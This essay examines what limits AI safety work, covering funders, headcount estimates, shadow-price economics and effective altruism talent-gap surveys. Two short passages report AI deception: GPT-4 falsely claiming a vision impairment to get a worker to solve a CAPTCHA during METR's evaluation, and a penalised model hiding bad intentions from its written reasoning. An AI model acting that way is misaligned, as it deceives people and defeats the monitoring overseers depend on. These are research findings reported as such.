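# What limits AI safety work: people, money, mentors or computing power

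## What goes into AI safety work, and who pays for it?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. It covers scientific research on AI models, tests of what they can do, and work on the laws and company rules that govern them. For more than a decade, people in the field have disagreed about whether its biggest shortage is of researchers, money, mentors, managers, grantmakers or computing power for experiments.

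Much of that argument took place within effective altruism, a movement that formed around 2010 and whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to see advanced AI as one of the world's most important problems, so what AI safety needed most mattered to their own decisions about jobs and donations. The movement produced 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and is named after roughly the number of hours in a working life.

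### What the work is and where people do it

Technical researchers study and change the models themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes approaches such as interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it arrives at an answer) and training methods meant to give a model safe aims. Other researchers build monitors and sealed-off test environments to limit the damage if that training fails.

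Evaluation is closer to product testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could be dangerous, ran an early, well-known evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and it asked a human worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. A METR researcher carried out the browser steps the model asked for, so the episode is better evidence that GPT-4 would deceive someone than that it could have completed the task alone.

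People who work on AI policy draft safety standards, work out how liability law should treat AI developers, advise governments, and write the safety frameworks that AI companies adopt for themselves.

This work happens in four kinds of organization: AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; nonprofits such as METR; university groups; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers often work across these groups. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, but the company led only 42 of them. On many of the others, its researchers were co-authors or mentors on projects led by others.

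### One project, from idea to paper

A hypothetical but typical project shows what resources AI safety work needs. OpenAI found that when it penalised a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model kept misbehaving but got better at keeping those intentions out of the text. Suppose a recent computer science graduate wants to know whether smaller models do the same, and whether a milder penalty avoids the problem.

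The project's *researcher* has an idea but probably can't tell whether it is any good. Somebody may have tried it already, or the obvious version of the experiment may have a flaw that she would need a year's experience in the field to notice. She needs a *mentor*, an experienced researcher who will spend an hour or so a week on her work. Newcomers usually find one through a fellowship, a paid training programme of some weeks or months in which they do research under supervision. MATS, which pairs them with established safety researchers, is among the most prestigious.

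Her mentor has a full-time job elsewhere and answers messages on Thursdays. In between, a *research manager* keeps the project on track by asking what she got done, talking her out of a third side experiment, and noticing when she is stuck and hasn't admitted it. This is a separate skill from having research ideas. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a survey of writing about hiring in the field, Zurek (2026) argues that a person can be a great research manager without being a great researcher.

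AI safety research also depends on people who do other kinds of work. Operations staff handle contracts and shared mailboxes and make sure researchers are paid on time. Field-building means bringing people and organisations into AI safety and helping them become effective, for example by setting up fellowships, finding mentors and choosing participants. People who work in operations, field-building or organisational leadership are called generalists.

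All of this needed a *funder's decision* before it could start. Months before the graduate applied, a grantmaker (someone who finds, assesses and recommends grants for a donor or foundation) looked at the fellowship's plans and judged that it would do more good than the other things the money could buy. If she wants to continue alone after the fellowship, someone will have to make the same judgement about her.

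The *money* has to cover much more than a researcher's salary. Tax returns from around 2022 show that total spending was 1.6 times the wage bill at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits. Doubling the salary is a fair rule of thumb, so a researcher paid $100,000 costs her employer about $200,000 a year, including taxes, insurance, office space and computers.

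Some of that goes on *compute*, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. One training run would prove very little, since the result might be a fluke of that run or model. If she tries five penalty strengths on three model sizes and repeats each combination three times, she must pay for 45 training runs. A few organisations share hardware with outsiders. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects*, a page about the nonprofit's support for other researchers, lists a compute cluster among its projects.

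Finally, she needs *access to a model*, which is distinct from compute. Her experiment changes how a model is trained, so she must be able to alter its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. She can do that if the developer has published the weights, but with a company's best model she can usually only send in questions and read the answers. She therefore can't check whether her finding holds for the most capable systems, however many chips she rents, though the company's own staff can.

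After a few months she writes up the result and either submits it to a conference, which accepts perhaps a quarter of submissions, or just posts it online, as much of the field does. A policy project would have needed hardly any compute, but Zurek points out that the work may require living in Washington or Brussels, and that some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance.

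### Who pays

Philanthropy funds most AI safety work outside companies and governments. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff mostly look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. Zurek guesses that it supplies well over half of all philanthropic money in the field. Acknowledgements in published work fit that guess, with 120 safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences crediting Coefficient Giving and ten crediting the next philanthropic funder.

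Other donors give through intermediaries. A donor adviser such as Longview Philanthropy helps wealthy people plan their giving and recommends grants. A pooled fund collects money from many donors, and a few people decide where it goes. One such fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, began in 2017 and makes small grants, often to individuals and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds mainly with the money of one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

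These funding sources are less independent than their separate names suggest. In 2022, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so a researcher who applied to the smaller fund after Open Philanthropy turned them down was still applying partly for Open Philanthropy's money. Adding up the funders' published totals therefore counts some dollars twice.

Governments fund AI safety work by employing people directly, as the UK does at its AI Security Institute, and by giving research grants to universities. Some of this grant money comes from philanthropists. For example, Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for safety research over 2023 and 2024.

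AI companies fund their own safety teams out of revenue and investors' money. This is the simplest arrangement for a researcher, because one employer provides the salary, manager, compute and model, and no outside grantmaker has to approve the work. But the employer also decides which questions its staff research and what they may publish.

### How many people work on it

Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. It cites a 2025 count of 1,100 but suspects that this is too low, and puts the real figure at "a few thousand" for all major AI risks together. It repeats that estimate in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which encourages readers to join the field partly because it is small. That gives the organisation some reason to prefer a low figure,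 so its upward correction is a little more believable. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours told a reader he was "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment alone (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He added that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates, which were still unpublished.

The 2025 count estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each organisation and arrived at roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. It could find only people whose employers look like AI safety organisations, so it probably missed many academics. Of 954 safety papers from the 2026 editions of two leading machine-learning conferences, only about 150 had a traceable tie to a known safety organisation or funder. (A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, using a fairly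 broad definition of safety, so many of the other authors may have no particular interest in catastrophic risks.) The count was also too high in places. For example, it listed 25 people for a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the staff work on the relevant risks.

Estimates of safety staff differ most for the AI companies. The 2025 count listed 15 people in technical safety and 10 in governance at OpenAI. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own tally of safety staff at the leading companies for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she found about 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI's safety staff can hardly have grown eightfold in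 half a year, so the two counts probably include different kinds of work as safety. Mentat notes that the column's tally does not define the term, which could cover jobs as different as alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, moderation of harmful content and policy work.

Any count also goes out of date quickly. Zurek could find no reliable estimate for 2026, but expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships that year. That is about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count, though not all of them will stay. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring, on behalf of MATS, to list every organisation in the field with its headcount and spending, but leaves the totals for a later report.

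The figure of 1,100 was probably close to a minimum for 2025, and the true number in 2026 is probably in the low thousands. That is still small. 80,000 Hours estimates that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. A headcount also doesn't show what the field lacks, since it would be the same for two thousand recent graduates as for two thousand experienced research leads.

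### What people do with the answer

A student about to finish a computer science degree could try to become a safety researcher, or she could take a well-paid software job and give away much of her salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. 80,000 Hours recommends both, along with operations, grantmaking, founding an organisation and a dozen other options, so she can't choose from its list alone. If good projects lack money, the software job looks like a good choice, because $200,000 in donations would pay for roughly one more researcher for a year. If the money is there but organisations can't find people worth hiring, she should apply to them. The field may instead have plenty of beginners and too few people able to supervise them. One more beginner would then add little, and she might do better to spend several years somewhere she can learn to supervise others.

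At the cost above, a donor with a million dollars can pay for five researcher-years, provided that five suitable people are available. If they aren't, the money will push up salaries or sit in an organisation's bank account, and the donor would do more good by paying for training or holding on to the money until there is someone to spend it on.

A large foundation can go further and try to remove the shortage itself by paying for fellowships, hiring more grantmakers or buying compute for researchers who have none. Its mistakes are also larger and take longer to show. A training programme that opens this year will not produce experienced researchers for several years, and by then something else may be scarce. The foundation can also misidentify the shortage. If donors hold back money because they see few promising projects, the apparent lack of funds is really a lack of people. Conversely,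 a field may have few trained people because for years nobody would pay to train them.

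## What does it mean for one input to hold back a research field?

The foundation's problem is easier to see in a hypothetical fellowship with 100 good applicants, money for 60 places, and 10 mentors who can each take 4 fellows. It trains only 40 fellows because its mentors can't supervise any more, so it turns away 60 good applicants and leaves the money for 20 places unspent.

### Fixed proportions and shadow prices

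In this fellowship no input can stand in for another. Every fellow needs one applicant, one funded place and a quarter of a mentor, so output is whichever of three numbers is smallest:

fellows trained = min(4 × mentors, good applicants, funded places)

An eleventh mentor would raise output from 40 to 44. Another applicant would add nothing, and neither would another dollar if money can't buy a mentor. Mentors are therefore the *binding constraint*, meaning that adding more of them would raise output even if everything else stayed fixed.

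An input's *shadow price* is the amount by which total output would rise if one more unit of that input were available. Here it is 4 fellows for a mentor and zero for an applicant or a funded place. It can differ from what anyone actually pays, and a mentor who volunteers has the same shadow price as one who charges. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans's Nobel lecture (1975), traces the idea to a booklet on factory planning that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published in 1939. The lecture includes the rule that a good has a price of zero if some of the available supply goes unused, which is why the fellowship's idle money is worth nothing to it.

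Shadow prices can change abruptly. With 20 mentors, the fellowship could supervise 80 people but pay for only 60, so it trains 60 and money becomes the binding constraint. Funding one more place would now add one fellow, while adding a twenty-first mentor would add none. If a donor had spent the year recruiting mentors based on the old figures, the mentors after the fifteenth would not have increased the number of fellows.

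With exactly 15 mentors, the fellowship runs out of supervision and money at the same point. Adding only a mentor or only a funded place adds no fellows, but adding one mentor and four funded places adds four. Someone who tested each input separately would wrongly conclude that neither was holding the fellowship back.

Several constraints can also bind at once with very different shadow prices. *Duality*, a chapter of a course text by Van Roy and Mason, gives the example of a factory that makes cars and trucks, with limited capacity for metal stamping, engine assembly, car assembly and truck assembly. The most profitable plan uses all the stamping and engine capacity. Another 1% of stamping capacity would be worth about $681,000 and another 1% of engine capacity about $92,000, while more car or truck assembly capacity would be worth nothing. These values hold only for small changes. If the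 factory adds enough engine capacity, truck assembly becomes a limit instead.

A shadow price also helps a buyer decide how much to pay for an input, but the buyer has to know which costs it already includes. Suppose a funder values each trained fellow at $100,000, each place costs $40,000, and the fellowship returns any money it doesn't use. An eleventh mentor would let the fellowship train four more fellows, who are worth $400,000 to the funder and whose places cost $160,000. The mentor's shadow price is the difference, $240,000, and the funder should pay up to that amount. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, a note on this common definition, warns that managers make mistakes about which costs are included. A funder who subtracted the cost of the places again would turn down mentors worth having.

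None of these figures measures how important an input is overall. If all the mentors left, the fellowship would train nobody, and the same is true of the money and the applicants, so each is in that sense responsible for all 40 fellows. The average can also mislead. With 20 mentors, the fellowship trains 3 fellows per mentor, yet the next mentor adds none. Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal figure, which is the difference one more person would make. When organisations in the late 2010s put dollar values on their recent hires, they were describing people they already had, and the next applicant might have done the job almost as well.

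### When one input can partly replace another

Few research inputs are that rigid. A mentor can take a fifth fellow and give each fellow a little less time, or a research manager can take over some of the weekly meetings. A researcher short of compute can think harder about which experiments to run.

Economists often describe this with a *constant elasticity of substitution* production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) use versions of it to study AI systems that do AI research. For two inputs it is:

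Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is the number of researchers and C is the amount of compute, though C could just as well stand for mentors. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers count relative to compute. The number ρ (rho) is at most 1 and sets how easily one input can replace the other. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), follows from it:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

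If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will use about 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is close to zero, the lab will hardly change the mix, because extra compute can do little to make up for having fewer researchers.

Every case in the table starts with 100 units of researchers and 100 of compute, weighted equally (a = ½), so output starts at 100. The number of researchers then increases while compute stays fixed.

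| Case | ρ | σ | Output with 2× the researchers | Output with 10× | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | approaches −∞ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Difficult substitution | −1 | 0.5 | 133 | 182 | 200 |
| Cobb-Douglas | approaches 0 | 1 | 141 | 316 | no ceiling |
| Easy substitution | 0.5 | 2 | 146 | 433 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | infinite | 150 | 550 | no ceiling |

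In the top row, the function becomes min(L, C), the same kind of rule as in the fellowship. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it is L^a × C^(1 − a). In the bottom row, it is a weighted sum of the inputs.

Apart from the top row, doubling the number of researchers gives similar results, between 133 and 150, while a tenfold increase gives anything from 182 to 550. So a field that grows a little from a reasonable balance will learn little about how well people can replace compute, but a plan to grow tenfold depends heavily on the answer. Below an elasticity of 1, adding researchers cannot raise the result above a fixed ceiling.

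The value of one more researcher comes from differentiating Y with respect to L:

∂Y/∂L = (1/ρ)(aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ − 1) × aρL^(ρ − 1)

The factors of ρ cancel. The large bracket equals Y^ρ, so raising it to the power (1/ρ − 1) gives Y^(1 − ρ). What remains is:

∂Y/∂L = a(Y/L)^(1 − ρ)

The same steps for compute give:

∂Y/∂C = (1 − a)(Y/C)^(1 − ρ)

These *marginal products* are the shadow prices of researchers and compute. If the field has some of each and ρ is finite, both are above zero, so more of either input would help. On the strict definition, such a field has no binding constraint, and the question of which input is "the" constraint may have no answer.

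That doesn't make the two equally valuable. Dividing one marginal product by the other, with equal weights, gives:

value of a unit of compute ÷ value of a unit of researchers = (L/C)^(1/σ)

Suppose researchers are ten times as plentiful as compute in these units. Another unit of compute is then worth about three times as much as another unit of researchers if the elasticity is 2, ten times as much if it is 1, and a hundred times as much if it is 0.5. Calling compute the constraint leaves out almost nothing important when the difference in value is a hundredfold, but when it is threefold, that description could discourage people who would have been useful.

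### Why good funders might leave no single shortage

One researcher and one chip are not comparable amounts, so a funder has to compare what each adds per dollar. If another $200,000 of compute would add more than another researcher at the same cost, money should move from salaries to compute. As compute becomes more plentiful its marginal product falls, while that of researchers rises. The funder should stop when the last dollar does equal good in both places. If a researcher costs w and a unit of compute costs r, that happens at:

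C/L = ((1 − a)/a × w/r)^σ

In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, this means spending the same amount on each input. Suppose a field has $10 million to spend, and $1 million buys one unit of either input. If it spends $9 million on researchers and $1 million on compute, its output is √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an even split would give 5. If it spends $6 million on researchers and $4 million on compute, its output is about 4.9, so an even split would add only about 2%. But the next dollar would still add 1.5 times as much output if spent on compute rather than researchers. An individual donor therefore has good reason to care about a shortage even when fixing it would barely change the field's total output.

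If capable funders have spent years moving money towards its best uses, the returns on different inputs should by now be fairly similar. Anyone who says that one input is worth ten times another per dollar should explain why the funders haven't already bought more of it, and there are some good explanations.

A shortage can last because training takes time. Suppose demand for AI safety mentors grows 20% a year and each mentor takes three years to train. If programmes always train enough people to meet this year's demand, demand will have grown to 1.2³, or about 1.73, times that level by the time those people finish. The field will then have only enough mentors to meet about 58% of demand for as long as this growth continues. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, analysed complaints about a lack of engineers and scientists in similar terms. According to a summary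 by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, the size of such a shortage depends on how fast demand grows, how quickly the market responds, and how strongly employers and workers react to changes in pay.

Money also can't quickly buy quality, and in some kinds of work quantity is no replacement for it. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. Leaving aside capital, his function is:

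output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

In Kremer's model, a product takes several tasks to make, and the worker on each task preserves some share of its value. These shares multiply, so five tasks done at 95% leave 77% of the full value, and ten leave 60%. Kremer also assumes that two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks can't replace one good one. The same may well be true of people who decide whether a research project is worth doing.

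Because the qualities multiply, each is worth more when the others are high. Imagine a project whose value depends on its mentor and its researcher. If the mentor's q is 0.9, replacing a researcher of 0.5 with one of 0.9 raises the product by 0.36. If the mentor's q is 0.5, the same replacement adds only 0.20. This is what makes mentors and trainees *complementary inputs*. (The usage can confuse, because economists often reserve "gross complements" for an elasticity of substitution below 1. In the production function above, more of one input makes the other more valuable at every elasticity short of infinity.)

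Kremer's model also predicts that strong people end up working together, because employers with the best staff gain the most from another excellent hire and will bid the most for one. A count of "100 good applicants" doesn't capture this, because a fellowship could have plenty of people who would do well under an outstanding mentor and hardly any who would do well under the mentors it has. Weak points may also do damage well beyond one project. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the idea to whole economies, where trouble at one point in a production chain can reduce output substantially if the inputs are complementary. Similarly, if a fellowship teaches bad research habits, its graduates will bring those habits to the organisations that hire them.

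Nobody runs the whole field, so money and mentors don't always end up in the same place. Suppose each mentor can supervise four fellows. One fellowship has 10 mentors and money for 20 places, and another has 5 mentors and money for 60. Each trains 20 fellows, and they honestly report different shortages, the first of money and the second of mentors. Moving the money for 20 places from the second to the first would raise their combined output from 40 fellows to 60 without adding mentors or money. In a market, prices can bring about this kind of exchange, and Koopmans describes how shadow prices can guide decisions made in separate departments or organisations. But mentors' hours in AI safety mostly have no price, and a fellowship with spare money has little reason to give it to another.

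An organisation can also solve its own problem without helping the field. If a fellowship short of mentors doubles its pay and hires a mentor from another fellowship that is equally short, its director could truthfully report that money had fixed its shortage. But if each mentor supervises four fellows, the first fellowship gains four fellows and the second loses four.

Some projects also need a minimum amount of every input before they produce anything. A new organisation might need a founder, three researchers and a year's funding, and produce nothing with only half of those. Koopmans notes that increasing returns, where production becomes more efficient as it grows, require different methods from the ones that yield shadow prices. Funders need to judge the whole package, because adding one input at a time would show no benefit until the last one arrived.

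### How to tell what is scarce

Economists who advise developing countries face much the same problem, because almost everything in a poor economy could be better. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik argues that some constraints matter more than others and that advisers should look for the most serious. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) set out ways to do this in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, and Santos and Hani (2021) apply them to skill shortages in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. If a lack of skills holds an economy back, skilled people should be expensive to hire, and investment and growth should rise when more of them become available. Firms should be trying to get around the shortage, and industries that need few skilled people should do better than those that need many. The comparison between industries is known as the "camels and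 hippos" test, because a place with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water.

Pay can help show whether a shortage of skilled people is holding back an economy. Workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than other Mexicans in 2010. They also earned 35.8% less than people elsewhere with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, so employers evidently weren't competing for the educated workers Chiapas had. In Panama, foreign managers earned 70% more than comparable locals, which suggests that firms badly needed what they brought. Pay is harder to interpret in AI safety, because companies that want engineers to build products can push up salaries for everyone, and a nonprofit may keep its pay low however much it needs people. Santos and Hani warn that observed prices mean little when something distorts them, as when electricity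 is cheap but the power keeps failing. Similarly, a mentor's time can be scarce even when the mentor is unpaid.

The most direct test of whether an input is holding a field back is to see what happens when its supply rises, because this comes closest to measuring the shadow price. The schooling gap between Chiapas and the rest of Mexico shrank from 3.2 years for people born in 1965 to 2.2 for those born in 1987. Yet relative wages in the state's three main sectors fell by 18% to 35% between 1990 and 2010, so lack of schooling was probably not the main thing holding Chiapas back. The test can mislead when several things change together. Thailand's economy took off as its schools improved, but Japanese firms were also arriving in large numbers. In research training, the test is also slow. A fellowship that added mentors this year could count its extra fellows within months but would wait years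 to learn whether they did good research.

A foundation with a large balance may be short of good projects, but it could equally be saving for later years or have too few staff to assess applications. It may also have set its *funding bar*, the expected value per dollar below which it declines a grant, higher than another donor would. An empty account is no better evidence of a money shortage, because almost any organisation could name a use for more money. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, draws on more than a decade of these diagnoses and reports that a shortage of finance is often hard to disprove.

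An employer may keep a post open for a year because nobody suitable exists, or because it offers too little. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense a shortage of scientists and engineers can exist. Alchian and Arrow, quoted in the blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*, observe that people often say "shortage" when they can't get something at its old price. Their example is the wartime "servant shortage" among households that could no longer afford servants. A vacancy is better evidence of a shortage if the employer has already raised the salary and still can't fill it. Even then, the employer may be happy to wait for someone exceptional because leaving the post empty does it little harm.

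Rejection rates can be high even when every applicant gets a place. If 100 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has ten places, every fellowship rejects 90% of its applicants. All 100 people can still get a place, because there are 100 places in total. Rejection rates can also be high in a field with too few qualified applicants, if many unqualified people apply. Kremer adds that when a team's output depends on the product of its members' skills, it is worth interviewing many people for one job to find somebody who matches the rest of the team.

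**What organisations say they would pay.** Organisations can answer a survey without spending anything, so it helps to compare their answers with what they do. In Ecuador 74% of firms offered formal training in 2017, one of the highest rates in the world, but fewer than 5% called a poorly educated workforce a major obstacle. In Chile fewer firms offered training, 58%, but 22% named workforce education as their biggest obstacle. In both cases, Santos and Hani treat the complaints as a better guide than the training rates to how much firms need skills. I would trust such complaints less in AI safety if the organisations making them were also asking donors to pay for recruitment.

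A waiting list for a mentor or a shared compute cluster shows that people want more than they can get at the current price, which is often zero. Almost anything useful will have a queue if it is free. People also ask for more when they expect rationing. A researcher who needs 45 training runs and expects to get half of what she requests will ask for 90. The length of the queue therefore matters less than what the people at the front would produce if their turn came sooner.

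If an input is scarce, we should expect people to find ways to work around it. If mentors are scarce, organisations should be setting up their own training or having research managers do more of the supervision. If compute is scarce, there should be a lot of work on theory and small models and little that needs large experiments, which is the camels-and-hippos test applied to research. But researchers may choose small models because they are easier to study, in which case they would choose them even with plenty of compute.

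With this many signs available, a determined advocate can find some evidence for any shortage. Mercer-Blackman likewise complains on the Asian Development Bank's blog that growth diagnostics seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost every issue can look like a major constraint in some context.

It helps to combine signs, as Santos and Hani do with the pay premium for graduates and graduate unemployment. A high premium and low unemployment suggest too few graduates, while a low premium and high unemployment suggest too little demand for them. If both are high, the likely problem is that graduates have the wrong skills or can't reach the jobs that need them. A research field resembles this last case if it pays its experienced people very well while many applicants find no work. More applicants of the same kind would do little to help such a field.

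## Why did people say in the late 2010s that AI safety lacked people, not money?

In 2012 effective altruism had plenty of interested people but hardly any money. Staff at 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year, so another $100,000 would have paid four of them, according to *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), an interview with Todd, who ran the organisation at the time. Many members chose to earn to give, and the movement's most successful organisation, GiveWell, researched which charities donors should support.

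Then much larger donors arrived. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, worked with GiveWell on the project that became Open Philanthropy. By late 2015 Open Philanthropy was giving away tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give as much as $8 billion. Elon Musk had also just donated $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

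### Todd's case for "talent gaps"

In November 2015 Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that the movement had failed to adjust. He defined a cause as talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a particular skill would produce much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary. The two can differ much only if something stops organizations from using the money to hire suitable people.

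Todd thought effective altruists had found so many funding gaps because they had looked for them. They began by asking how to spend money well, which led them to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, where a couple of staff could put millions of dollars to use. A post on the movement's forum had used that charity to argue that 50–80% of members should earn to give in the long run. Todd replied that starting from GiveWell or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would lead to the opposite conclusion, because neither needed much extra money.

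AI safety was one of Todd's examples of a cause already short of people. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had won large academic grants and might not be able to fill all the posts. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million to Musk's donation, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but saw too few capable ones. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, since the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. Some funders worried instead that the research might not be tractable at all, and their priority was for somebody to demonstrate progress.

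He expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years as their careers advanced, and that Open Philanthropy would have to spend well over $400 million a year to use up its $8 billion. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of capable workers nearly as fast. He thought a funding gap would remain easier to close than a shortage of people in the longer term, because money can come from any donor, while a trusted team takes years to build.

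His most useful argument about AI safety, made in a footnote, is that a donor would find it hard to oversee ordinary computer scientists who don't care about catastrophic risk. The questions are vague, the donor can't tell from day to day whether the work is going well, and the researchers may struggle even to guess which lines of work the donor would value. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It hardly arises with malaria nets, because a donor can count them. In AI safety, it means that once a donor has funded everyone who shares the aim and can do the work, further money achieves much less.

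Todd concluded that fewer people should earn to give and more should build the expertise to work on problems directly, as researchers, policy specialists, managers or founders. He still recommended that some people earn to give, such as those with a real chance of a very high income and those unsure which cause to support. He also made exceptions for some causes. Groups campaigning against factory farming had enthusiastic volunteers but too little money to hire them, and cash transfers to very poor people could absorb almost any amount of money.

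### What organisation leaders said

Todd suggested measuring talent gaps by asking leaders how they would weigh money against hires. The survey in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) had 38 respondents, mostly people at a leaders' meeting in Oakland that August. The next survey, in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37.

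Few of these survey respondents worked on AI safety. In 2018, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had one respondent each. Another three came from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, which studied AI among other risks, and three worked at 80,000 Hours itself.

The 2017 survey asked leaders how much money they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire, senior or junior, being unavailable for anyone to hire for a further three years. The 2018 version asked about the person having to stop working "for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Both questions made the person unavailable to every employer, so a careful respondent would have counted losses to the world and not just to one employer. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 4, how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding each held back their organisation.

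| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $0.5–19 million | $0.38–20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000–1 million | $60,000–3.2 million |
| Talent constraint, mean rating | 2.6 | 2.8 |
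| Funding constraint, mean rating | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The means are almost useless. In the original 2017 write-up, leaving out one answer cut the mean for a senior hire from $7.6 million to $3.6 million, which implies that one person answered roughly $100 million. The medians are better, but each comes from about 25 people whose answers varied by a factor of 50. The apparent tripling for senior hires between the two years could easily come from the new wording and a slightly different group of respondents.

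In the 2017 survey, leaders also estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants doubled, adjusted for quality. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. So leaders did think people were scarcer, but they also thought more money would help a good deal, which is hard to tell from the million-dollar figures alone.

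80,000 Hours also asked in 2018 how much Open Philanthropy should pay for the movement to gain one person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and for an AI strategy researcher it was $1.4 million. These figures cover a whole career rather than three years. They also depend on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would come out of other grants that year, and others out of a global health grant decades later.

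The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the 2019 survey with help from 80,000 Hours, and 33 of the 56 people invited replied. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) reported that ratings of talent and funding constraints had changed very little. This time the scale came with definitions, and an organisation was supposed to give itself the lowest talent rating if it could hire many outstanding people given the money or the capacity to absorb them. So in principle, a group with excellent applicants but nobody to manage them should no longer have called itself talent-constrained. When respondents described other constraints in their own words, they mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and onboard new staff far more often than anything else.

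### What the dollar figures measured

These sums were answers to a hypothetical question, and 80,000 Hours thought most respondents had spent only a couple of minutes on it. Those in 2018 may also have remembered the previous year's published results. A leader can picture the gap a colleague would leave more easily than how the team would adapt or what $3 million could buy. Leaders also had some reason to give high figures, which made their staff and their own work look valuable, although a high figure might also put off donors.

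The sums are also hard to reconcile with how few people the organisations hired. If a junior employee was worth $450,000 over three years, hiring several more would have made sense. But 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* (2019) estimated that about 20 groups had only 20 to 40 openings a year between them and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

The first explanation it gave was that the figures were simply wrong, which it considered quite likely. But large values were not absurd in themselves. GiveWell, for example, had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities. A new employee who made that giving 2% more effective would add the equivalent of $6 million over three years, before subtracting salary and management time. This example gives little support to similar figures for AI safety researchers, because most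 AI safety groups did not direct large amounts of other people's donations.

A recent hire may also be worth much more to an employer than the next candidate. 80,000 Hours imagined three candidates whose work would be worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, each of whom would use $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After subtracting that time, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first candidate's work is worth only 36% more than the second's, but hiring the first adds five times as much. Leaders could therefore value a recent hire very highly and still have no reason to hire the next candidate.

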